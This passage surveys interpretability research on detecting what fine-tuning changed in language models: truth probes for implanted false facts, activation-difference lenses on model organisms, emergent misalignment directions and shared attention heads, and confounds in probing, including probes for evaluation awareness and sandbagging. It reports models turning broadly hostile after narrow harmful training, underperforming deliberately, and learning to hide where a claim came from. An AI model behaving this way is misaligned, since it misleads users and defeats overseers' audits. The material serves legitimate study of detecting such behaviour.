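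To summarise the results, they measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance a probe recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{probe}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, and the best probe scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap.

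The choice of layer matters because late layers can look just as good on Alice's questions. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose margin over 0.5 was at least 95% of the best layer's margin, measured on the kind of questions used in training. This rule requires no examples of untruthful answers.

They also tried to flag Bob's questions without any examples of them. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the probes' scores across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new question's scores fell from it. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. The name "Bob" alone probably doesn't explain this, because it also appeared in datasets where fine-tuning had hardly changed the answers, and detection was much weaker there.

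These models were a favourable case for probing. The fine-tuning that taught them Bob's errors also required correct answers for Alice, so it did not push them to forget those answers. Training a model on a false claim in every context is a harder test.

### False facts in synthetic documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted facts in models by training them on documents that present those facts as true. For a claim such as "professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes" (350°F is normal), they had a language model write 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other texts consistent with the claim. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B with LoRA on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They implanted 24 false facts this way, usually one per model.

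They used "belief" as shorthand for three measurable things: whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, whether it keeps to the fact when challenged, and whether its hidden states resemble those for genuine knowledge. Most of the fine-tuned models did well on the first two. They used the false fact when writing code or making rough estimates, and they defended it in debates with another model. Models held to the least plausible facts less reliably. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to find the error in a text.

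To test the hidden states, Slocum and colleagues first trained an ordinary truth probe, a logistic regression at layer 35, on 200 true and false statements on unrelated topics, such as whether a named airline is a company. They then applied it to multiple-choice questions about each implanted fact, once with the false answer filled in and once with the correct one. An implanted fact passed on a question only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the correct answer as false. Most facts passed on a large share of their questions, but the most egregious ones did not.

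However, false facts also passed this test when the researchers put them in the model's prompt, with no fine-tuning. Those models often abandoned the claim as soon as someone challenged it. The probe may therefore partly measure whether a statement fits what the model has just read. The probe also made errors when the same claims appeared as ordinary chat answers, classifying many false ones as true even in the model without implanted facts.

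### Probing across 59 topics

An ordinary truth probe uses one direction, and implanted facts might differ from genuine knowledge along another. Slocum and colleagues searched for such a direction using a method they call adversarial probing. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single copy of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics they had not trained the model on. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out.

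Leaving the test topic out of the probe's training data keeps it from succeeding by memorising that "450°F" marks a false statement about baking. To classify a new topic correctly, the probe must use something that false implanted facts have in common.

The model was fine-tuned on thousands of synthetic documents about the implanted false facts. A probe trained without implanted true facts could therefore learn to label a statement false whenever it matches the synthetic documents, which works for every implanted false fact. The same pipeline produced the documents for the implanted true facts, so the rule fails on those. Including them in the probe's training data pushes the probe towards features related to truth.

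| Kind of false fact | Example | Result of the adversarial probes |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Missed all |
| Earlier event | Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical claim | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Detected |
| Egregious claim | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Detected |

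Removing the implanted true facts from the training data led the probes to detect more of the false earlier events. Training on synthetic documents therefore leaves a trace unrelated to truth, and including the true facts had kept the probes from relying on it.

The control can't remove every such trace. Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break down a similar probe into more interpretable features. Some related to falsehood, such as features for conspiracy theories and false statements about geography. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to things being normal and conventional. The synthetic documents used far more words for surprise than ordinary web text, so the probe may partly detect that the model learned a fact as unexpected.

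A fact can be distinguishable for this reason without the model disbelieving it. People can remember that a fact surprised them and still believe it. Showing disbelief would require evidence that the difference affects the model's behavior, for example that the model stops relying on the fact when the stakes are high.

Slocum and colleagues describe the facts the probes missed as linearly indiscriminable from genuine knowledge, but the experiment shows only that directions learned from 59 other topics at one layer did not generalize to these facts. The original model also did not know what really happened after its training data ended, so for facts about later events there may have been no contradiction to detect.

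### Belief probes in 2026

Later studies applied truth probes to other kinds of fine-tuning. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained models to speak as historical figures such as Darwin, then probed them on false statements that people of that time believed. They compared these models with one fine-tuned on bad medical advice that showed emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. They scaled the probe scores so that false statements average 0 and true statements average 1. The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B.

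| Fine-tuning | Shift in the probe's score | False claims defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written in character | +0.05 | 14% |
| Longer character training from a written description | +0.12 | 62% |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% |

The first model spoke convincingly in character, but its truth scores hardly moved and it usually withdrew the false claims when challenged. The second defended its false claims about as often as the misaligned model did, though its truth scores shifted less than half as much. The comparison isn't exact, because the shift of 0.28 is for statements that deny or praise historical atrocities, while the other two shifts are for outdated beliefs.

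Fine-tuning also rotated the truth direction, so Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe on each fine-tuned model. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions was about 0.58 for the misaligned model and 0.40 on average for the longer character training. The character training rotated the direction more but shifted the scores less, another sign that the angle between two probes is a poor measure of what has changed. They also warn that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it.

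Different tests of belief can give conflicting results for the same model. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, with five levels of wrongness. The models learned to write wrong answers but, when given a choice, still put more probability on the correct answer than on a wrong one. However, the more wrong the training answers were, the less well a truth probe separated answers of that kind from correct ones. Bad behaviour on unrelated questions also increased, rising from 4% of answers at the lowest level to over 60% at the highest for models trained on mathematics.

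In a second experiment, they trained the model to assert false versions of 12 facts about current events, one at a time. They subtracted the probe's average score for the false version from its average score for the true version, then divided the difference by the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. The model misbehaved more when this remaining margin was larger, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on two sets of test questions.

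In the first experiment, misbehaviour was highest where the probe separated true from false least well, but in the second it was highest where the probe separated them best. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute both results to inconsistency between what a model asserts and what it represents as true. They may be right, but their explanation could fit either result, and a correlation across 12 facts can't establish the cause.

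The framing of the false fact also mattered. When the training data described a world in which the fact was true, the model misbehaved less for 11 of the 12 facts than when its training answers came from instructions to assert the fact. In most cases, the probe also scored the false version above the true one. Slocum and colleagues had similarly found that adding a warning that a document was false did little to stop a model from adopting a plausible claim, but training it on chats in which it had to pretend the claim was true prevented belief altogether.

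An implanted fact may also look true because the model has become worse at separating truth from fiction in general. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, call this "reality drift". They trained Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents and tested it on people, companies and other things that the documents never mentioned. Before training, a truth probe scored statements that real things exist an average of 30.0 percentage points higher than statements that invented things exist. Afterwards, the gap was 9.7 points. When they trained the LoRA adapter on the version of the model without chat training and then added it to the chat model, the gap was 18.6 points.

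A simple completion test also showed a weaker distinction between real and invented things, but much of the change came from invented things seeming real. When asked whether Harry Potter was real or fictional, the model gave "real" a probability of 55%, up from 1%. The probe's scores changed mainly because real things seemed less real. Their average score fell from 76% to 60%, while the average for invented things rose only from 45% to 50%.

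Reality drift is probably a smaller problem for the main models of Slocum and colleagues. They put a special tag at the start of each synthetic document, and Nutter and colleagues found that such a tag removes most of the drift in the completion test. Slocum and colleagues also mixed in ordinary web pages, except when training the model with 40 implanted facts. Anyone who probes an implanted fact can check for drift by also scoring unrelated false statements. If those have moved towards "true" too, the implanted fact's score is weaker evidence about that fact.

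A belief test becomes less trustworthy once researchers train a model to pass it. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to accept any claim placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They used the Jacobian lens to measure how strongly the model's hidden states favoured words such as "false" and "wrong". False claims in the tag produced a strong signal in the original model, but after fine-tuning the signal was about as weak as for true facts.

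They then rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the tag, the same behavior they used to measure belief. The model's scores improved, but they caution that rewarding the measured behavior makes the scores harder to trust, since the model may have learned only to hide where the claim came from. The lens readings stayed low after this training. The readings are better evidence than the scores because the reward didn't include them, but they would lose that advantage if a developer used them as a training target.

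## Average differences between fine-tuned and base models

A researcher who downloads a fine-tuned model may have no idea what to probe for. One way to get a first clue is to run the same texts through the fine-tuned model and its base model, subtract the base model's hidden states from the fine-tuned model's, and average the result. For n texts, the average activation difference at layer ℓ and position j is

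$$\bar{\delta}(\ell, j) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\, h^{\text{ft}}_i(\ell, j) - h^{\text{base}}_i(\ell, j) \,\big]$$

Unlike a probe, the average difference needs no labels. It measures what fine-tuning changed across all the texts, while a probe measures how well two groups of texts separate.

Averaging the differences between the two models' hidden states over many texts preserves the shift that all the texts share and mostly cancels changes that vary from text to text. Suppose fine-tuning shifts every text's hidden state by the same vector of length 1 and also adds a change of length 10 in a random direction for each text. Over 10,000 texts, the average of the random changes has a length of about 10/√10,000 = 0.1, while the shared shift still has a length of 1.

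A probe tends to miss a common shift, since the shift leaves the AUROC unchanged. Conversely, if fine-tuning pushed the retailer's 200 angry messages one way and the 200 calm ones equally far the other way, the two groups would be easier to separate with a probe, but the average difference would be zero.

### Turning a difference into words

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, using 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had been trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, six had been trained on harmful advice, six were Taboo models with a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers written by another model.

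They ran 10,000 ordinary texts, unrelated to the fine-tuning, through both versions of each model. At the middle layer, they averaged the activation differences separately for each of the first five tokens, which gave five vectors per organism. If every text starts with the same marker token, the difference at that token is the same for every text and needs no averaging.

They then used two methods to translate the vectors into words. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the vector, as if it were the last hidden state, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Patchscope gives the model a prompt that repeats words in a pattern like "lamp → lamp, river → river, ?" and inserts a scaled copy of the vector at the last token. The model tends to continue the pattern with a word that matches the vector. Patchscope gave better results.

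For the cat-loving model, the top ten tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the texts had nothing to do with cats. For a model trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Across the organisms, a language model judged 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens to be relevant to the fine-tuning. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of the five positions.

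The vectors also worked for steering. Minder and colleagues added a scaled copy to every position while the fine-tuned model answered 20 everyday requests, using the largest scale that kept the answers coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model with a preference for cats wrote about a "cozy cat coffee". In general, the steered answers closely resembled the fine-tuning data. The researchers call the whole procedure the Activation Difference Lens.

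### An automated investigator with and without the lens

Minder and colleagues had an automated investigator based on GPT-5 interpret the word lists, because a person who already knows the answer can easily read meaning into them. The investigator received the lists and some steered answers, could ask both models a limited number of questions, and had to describe what the fine-tuning was for. In runs without the lens, it received ordinary answers to the same 20 requests. A second language model, which was given the correct answer, graded each description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 required identifying the broad objective, and higher grades required details.

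| Investigator's evidence | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lens results and 5 questions | 91% of organisms | 30% |
| Lens results and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The investigator usually identified the subject of the fine-tuning but identified its exact content much less often. For one model trained on false baking facts, it described the fine-tuning as technical culinary instruction with an emphasis on scientific terms, and this description scored a 3. Without the lens, the investigator did well mainly on the Taboo models, which openly reveal that they are playing a guessing game.

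A newer method translates activation differences into sentences instead of single words. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the method named the secret word for most Taboo models but did not match the Activation Difference Lens on models fine-tuned on harmful advice. This may be because its descriptions focused more on the format of the text than on the subject of the fine-tuning.

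### Overfitting to uniform data

A model fine-tuned on baking documents carries a trace of baking even while it processes unrelated text. Minder and colleagues explain this as overfitting. Every fine-tuning document is about baking, so the model can reduce its training loss by representing "baking" all the time, and the data includes no text on other subjects where doing so would increase the loss.

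To test this, they removed the shift and measured what happened to the model's predictions. Let u be the vector of length 1 that points along the average difference. They replaced each hidden state of the fine-tuned model with

$$\tilde{h} = h^{\text{ft}} - \big[(h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}) \cdot u\big]\, u$$

which restores the base model's value along u and leaves every other direction alone. If the explanation is right, this should make predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents and better on ordinary text. Both happened in Qwen3-1.7B and a Llama model. In Gemma 3 1B, predictions got much worse on the fine-tuning documents but slightly worse on ordinary text too. Control directions, taken from the difference between two random hidden states of the base model, had a similar effect on ordinary text in that model. Fine-tuning seems to have changed Gemma's hidden states so much that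 restoring the base model's value along almost any direction does some harm.

If uniform data cause the trace, more varied data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 synthetic documents and mixed in ordinary web text. Adding 4,000 web texts reduced the trace substantially, and with 40,000 web texts the investigator's average grade never rose above 2. Some models also learned the false facts less well. In Llama 3.2 1B, 4,000 web texts were enough to remove the trace, but the model's acceptance of the false facts also fell. This loss was much smaller in the other models, so a model can hold a false fact without showing a clear trace of it in the average activation difference.

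### A warning about model organisms

Minder and colleagues' results suggest that many model organisms are an easier test than models that acquired a property less artificially. Narrow fine-tuning left the strongest readable trace, fine-tuning on moderately broad subjects left a weaker one, and ordinary chat training, which covers a huge variety of subjects, left little or none.

The trace of narrow fine-tuning can stand out even against the effects of chat training. One experiment compared the fine-tuned chat model with the version from before chat training, so the difference included the effects of both stages. The investigator still identified the false facts about as well as before.

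A method that succeeds on a sleeper agent or a model with implanted facts may fail on a model whose training was more varied. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated text as possible into the fine-tuning data while checking that the model still learns the intended property. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, found that comparing activations reveals hidden behaviour only if the behaviour leaves a trace on ordinary text. They also found false alarms, as two apparent detections disappeared when they compared the model with a control fine-tuned on the same prompts with normal answers.

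The retailer's 20,000 complaints are also uniform, so the average difference would probably translate into words like "refund" and "delivery". An outsider could learn from those words what the fine-tuning data were about, but the retailer already knows that and still couldn't tell from them whether the model treats angry customers differently.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from narrow harmful training data to unrelated topics. Betley and colleagues first saw it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers, some of them misogynistic or hostile to humanity, to about 20% of questions unrelated to code (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*). Turner and colleagues later produced the same effect with bad medical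 advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used sparse autoencoders to compare hidden states before and after such fine-tuning. According to Drake and Eberstadt's summary, it found that the fine-tuning activated a "misaligned persona" feature already present in GPT-4o, and that steering with this feature could strengthen or weaken the behaviour.

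Most other studies look for a misalignment direction within the fine-tuned model alone, usually the difference of means between its hidden states for misaligned and aligned answers. Unlike the average activation difference, this direction needs labels, which usually come from a language model acting as judge. To compare the directions u and v from two fine-tuned models, researchers use the cosine similarity:

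$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on the same linear representation of general misalignment, which can be used to control the behaviour. In an earlier paper by the same researchers, most of the cosine similarities between the models' directions were above 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of less than 37°. Chance cannot explain this agreement, because two random directions in 5,120 dimensions would typically have a cosine within 0.03 of zero.

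*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* found a similar pattern in the weights. Fine-tuning on different harmful datasets produced weight changes with relatively high cosine similarities, and models with weights partway between two such fine-tunes were still coherent and broadly misaligned.

### Why the broad solution wins

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and stay harmless otherwise. Soligo and colleagues found a linear representation of this narrow solution too, but models learned it only when the training loss included a KL divergence term that penalised departures from the original model's output probabilities. The broad solution had a lower training loss than the narrow one, was more robust to perturbations, and had more influence on the model's predictions for the kind of text used in pre-training.

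This fits the overfitting explanation for readable traces. A model that gives bad advice only on medical questions has to distinguish them from other questions. If every training example is medical, a general shift towards harmful answers fits the data just as well without this distinction.

Minegishi and colleagues propose that the shift spreads because of superposition, in which a model has more features than dimensions, so feature directions overlap. If the direction for reckless medical advice has a cosine of 0.3 with the direction for malice, then moving hidden states 10 units along the first also moves them 3 units along the second. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Minegishi and colleagues found that the closeness of such features predicts whether emergent misalignment appears.

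Overlapping directions can't fully explain broad misalignment, because the fine-tuning method also matters. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. The model gave misaligned answers to 3.4% of general questions after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning, although the features overlapped equally at the start of both runs. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn insecure code directly, while LoRA relies on a broad shift as a shortcut. But full fine-tuning on bad medical advice also caused broad misalignment, so the result is not a general reason to avoid LoRA.

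In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) computed activation differences between fine-tuned and base models separately for the training prompts and for unrelated test prompts. They fitted PCA to the training-prompt differences and used the mean and the first 128 components to reconstruct the test-prompt differences. At the last prompt token, the reconstructed and real differences had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9. Some of this agreement may come from a shift common to all prompts, because the reconstruction includes the mean.

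They also found that differences were easier to reconstruct for test prompts whose hidden states resembled those of the training prompts. At layer 32, this resemblance explained 84% of the variation in reconstruction quality, compared with 3% when random directions replaced the training components. Random directions are a weak control because 128 of them capture about the same small share of almost any vector in 5,120 dimensions. Components from a harmless fine-tune would be a stronger control.

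In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt in the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers from the fine-tuned model, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure makes the relationship look stronger than it is, because they averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer. But the pattern held across many layers, and the same calculation on the original models' answers gave a correlation of only −0.07.

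### A test for a shared circuit

Two models could have the same misalignment direction but use different parts of the network to produce it. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026), Haseeb and Tahir looked for common parts in three LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on medical, financial and sports advice.

They first found each fine-tuned model's misalignment direction at layer 23. Then they took the 368 attention heads below that layer one at a time, copied each head's output from the fine-tuned model into the original model, and measured how far this moved the original model's hidden state towards that direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three fine-tunes. Random rankings would produce even one such head only about once in a thousand attempts, although fine-tunes of the same model are likely to have somewhat similar rankings whatever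 they learn.

Next they reversed the test, replacing the outputs of the top five heads in each fine-tuned model with the original model's. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of five heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
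| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers were no less coherent after the replacement. The financial and sports models clearly depend on these heads, but most of the medical model's misalignment remained. In the medical model, replacing these heads reduced misalignment by 10.6 percentage points more than replacing random heads did, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 20.2.

Haseeb and Tahir also copied the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another. They measured how much more likely the model was to give a fixed misaligned answer than an aligned one. On average, the copied outputs had between 59% and 119% of the effect of the model's own. At least by this measure, heads trained on sports advice can largely replace heads trained on medical advice.

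The behavioural tests used only nine prompts, and each dataset had one training run. All the fixed answers came from the medical model. Copying a head's output also copies the effects of earlier layers on that head, so the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning changed the head itself. In a small control, replacing the medical model's five heads in a model trained on good medical advice barely affected which answers it preferred, which supports the claim that the heads matter for misalignment in particular.

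### Do turning points in the weights matter?

A related question is when a model acquires the shared direction. Turner and colleagues tracked the weights of a rank-1 LoRA adapter during training and reported that the weights changed direction sharply at about the time misalignment appeared. Such a turn would be useful because a developer could watch for it without testing the model's answers.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to replicate this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and risky financial advice. They trained the model on bad advice, then good, then bad again, and also in the opposite order. At each step t, they took the adapter's vector v and compared its position five steps earlier and five steps later:

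$$c(t) = \cos(v_{t+5} - v_t,\; v_{t-5} - v_t)$$

The value of c is −1 when the vector moves in a straight line and 1 when it reverses direction. Rao and colleagues saw a sudden peak in c around step 200 of the first phase, but it did not match the changes in misalignment. In later phases, c had many peaks and troughs, whether the model was becoming more or less misaligned.

Simple noise can produce peaks like these. In a high-dimensional random walk, c is close to 0. If the vector only jitters independently around a fixed point, c averages about 0.5, because both differences include the jitter in v(t). A rise from −1 may therefore mean only that steady movement has slowed. Rao and colleagues left out the smallest movements, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. A turn, like an arc in a PCA plot of checkpoints, means little until researchers compare it with what an uneventful path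 would produce.

A mismatch weakens their evidence against turning points. The peak they describe comes from the rank-1 adapter, but the misalignment scores they compare it with come from runs with larger, rank-32 adapters. They reported equally irregular paths in both set-ups, so the turn is at best an unreliable signal, but they did not rule out a link between the turn and misalignment in Turner and colleagues' original runs.

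In the second part of the replication, about 40 examples of good advice at first seemed to cure the model, and it stayed cured even when training on bad advice resumed. Rao and colleagues then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. A researcher who had compared hidden states before and after the apparent cure might have taken a direction for long answers to be a direction for good behaviour.

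Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment itself but did not test whether different datasets produce the same direction in the hidden states. Their results weaken the claims about sudden transitions and easy reversal more than the claim of convergence.

### What a shared direction establishes

Li and colleagues tested convergence more directly by including datasets in a different format. They rewrote some of the advice as code without changing its content. For example, a question about blood donation became a request to complete a function, and the bad advice became the function's return value. They then compared the misalignment directions from the resulting models, averaging over layers.

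| Model | Fine-tuning datasets compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

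The high similarities occur among datasets in which a user asks a question and gets a conversational answer, so much of what those directions share may come from the format. Alternatively, the directions from code may be noisier, which would lower their cosine similarities, since changing the format also cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half.

Ablating the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but ablating the insecure-code model's direction raised them to 15.3%. Noise can't easily explain these opposite effects. A developer who assumed that there was one universal misalignment direction, and so removed the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model, would have increased its misaligned answers.

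A direction that clearly affects behaviour may not be the only one that does. Drake and Eberstadt took a direction from one fine-tuned model and added it to another model that shared only its pre-training. This made 2.8% of the second model's answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. A direction they built by a different procedure also caused misalignment, although it overlapped only modestly with the first.

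They also steered models away from the direction while training them on bad medical advice. The rate of misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 24% to 50% in the 7B model, while steering with random directions caused no increase. If misalignment depended only on this direction, steering away from it should have prevented misalignment. Training apparently produced another solution that fit the data but generalised even worse.

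A high cosine similarity between fine-tunes of the same base model therefore shows that they share something, but identifying it takes controls. Suppose the retailer fine-tunes a second copy of its model on hotel complaints, and the two average activation differences have a cosine of 0.8. Both models learned to write replies in the same format. If that contributes a common vector f of length 2, and each model also has a vector of length 1 for its own subject, perpendicular to everything else, the cosine is

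$$\frac{(f + m_1) \cdot (f + m_2)}{\lVert f + m_1 \rVert \, \lVert f + m_2 \rVert} = \frac{4}{\sqrt{5} \times \sqrt{5}} = 0.8$$

The format alone would account for all the agreement. To check, the researcher can fine-tune control models on neutral messages with replies in the same format, then subtract a control's average difference from each of the two original differences. If the two models share only the format, the cosine should fall to about zero. Each model needs its own control, trained on different messages, because subtracting the same control from both would put that control's peculiarities into both vectors. If these peculiarities also had a length of 1, they would produce a cosine of 0.5 by themselves.

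## Tests for confounds in probing datasets

A probe can score perfectly on held-out texts without detecting the property it was trained to detect, because another property may vary together with the labels. Cross-validation can't expose this confound, since the test texts contain it too, and neither can a control task with random labels. A test for the confound needs texts that have one of the two properties without the other.

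### Three benchmarks for three kinds of reasoning

Sahoo and colleagues built their 750 problems to show how easily a confound can produce a striking result. There are 250 problems each for deduction (drawing conclusions that must follow from the premises), induction (generalising from examples) and abduction (choosing the best explanation for some observations). Following common practice, they took each type from a different benchmark. The deduction problems come from LogiQA 2.0, the induction problems are science questions from ARC-Challenge, and the abduction problems come from αNLI.

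At layer 32 of Qwen3-14B, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% cross-validated accuracy, and a UMAP plot showed three clean clusters. But a probe for the benchmark necessarily reached 100% too, because the two sets of labels differ only in name.

The benchmarks differ in several ways unrelated to reasoning. αNLI offers two answer options and the others offer four, so a classifier given only the number of options could reach 67% by labelling every two-option problem abductive and guessing between the other types. Sahoo and colleagues report 33.3% for such a classifier, so theirs evidently did not learn this rule. When they left out αNLI, the probe still separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly, so vocabulary, topic or some other difference must also be enough to distinguish benchmarks.

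They then tried to remove the format from the hidden states by residualisation. They fitted a regression that predicts each hidden state from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response, and subtracted the prediction. A new probe on what remained was right about 33.5% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that format explained the entire separation.

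### What residualisation removes

That conclusion does not follow, because accuracy would have fallen to chance whatever the model represents. Suppose the hidden state for a problem from benchmark k is

$$h_i = s_k + m_k + \varepsilon_i$$

where s is the effect of the benchmark's format, m is the effect of the reasoning type and ε is everything else. Each benchmark has only one reasoning type, so the regression can't separate s from m. Its best prediction for a problem is the benchmark's average hidden state, which includes both, and subtracting it leaves residuals that average zero for every type. As in the earlier sarcasm example, logistic regression then learns zero weights. Even a model with a perfect linear representation of deduction would fail this test.

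Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may remove genuine signal along with the format. In fact it must remove all the linear signal, apart from a small remainder left by its penalty on large weights. The drop to 33.5% is therefore not evidence about whether Qwen3-14B represents reasoning type, and neither is the original 100%, because this dataset can't distinguish the two possibilities.

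Residualisation is more informative when the confound and the label overlap only partly. Code a balanced label y and a balanced confound c as 1 or −1, with a correlation of ρ, and suppose the hidden state depends only on the label, moving by a·y along some direction. A regression on c alone predicts aρc. Among texts with y = 1, c averages ρ, so the average residual is

$$a - a\rho \cdot \rho = a(1 - \rho^2)$$

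Residualisation keeps 64% of the genuine signal when the correlation is 0.6, 19% when it is 0.9, and none when it is 1, as in this study.

Two other tests in the study don't rely on residualisation. In the first, Sahoo and colleagues steered the model on at most 15 problems it had answered wrongly, by adding the difference between two reasoning types' average hidden states at layer 32. The model then got 40.0% of them right, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same length. Five random directions did at least as well, which gives p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286.

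This is weak evidence that the direction has no effect. On 15 problems, the gap between 40.0% and 31.7% is little more than one problem. With 20 random directions, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so only a direction that beat all 20 could have passed the usual 0.05 threshold.

The second test compared the model's written solutions with short descriptions of each reasoning type. The closest description was the intended one for 42.5% of solutions, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. Sahoo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way throughout. With several hundred solutions, a nine-point gap is too large to be luck, but the benchmarks' different topics could also have caused it.

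### Every label in every source

To separate reasoning type from source, each source must contain every type. The difference between deductive and inductive problems from the same source a is then

$$(s_a + m_{\text{ded}}) - (s_a + m_{\text{ind}}) = m_{\text{ded}} - m_{\text{ind}}$$

and the format cancels. A researcher could write all three kinds of problem about the same short passages, with four options each, and repeat this in several formats. A probe trained on some formats and tested on the others would have to use something that the reasoning types share across formats.

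Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used nearly this design. Earlier studies had trained probes to tell test questions from ordinary requests and treated the probes' success as evidence that models recognise when someone is testing them. Test questions usually have a rigid format, such as multiple choice, so Devbunova varied format and purpose separately. The table shows the percentage of prompts that probes at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as tests.

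| Prompts | Probe trained on the first two rows | Probe trained on all four rows |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chats | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The same kind of request rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The first probe had learned the format of the requests. Rewriting them in a formal academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect on its output.

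The second probe's success is harder to interpret. Format no longer predicts the label, but the source still does, since all ShareGPT text is labelled as ordinary use and all MuTual text as a test. The probe could have learned what ShareGPT requests are typically about. The opening line of a dialogue also contains little to mark it as part of a test, so 100% accuracy on MuTual suggests that the probe was identifying the dataset.

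### Text that gives the label away

A probe may also detect a behaviour from text that reveals it. If a system prompt contains an instruction to do badly on a test, a probe for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) could succeed by detecting that instruction. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) examined probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. Filtering out tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts and written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

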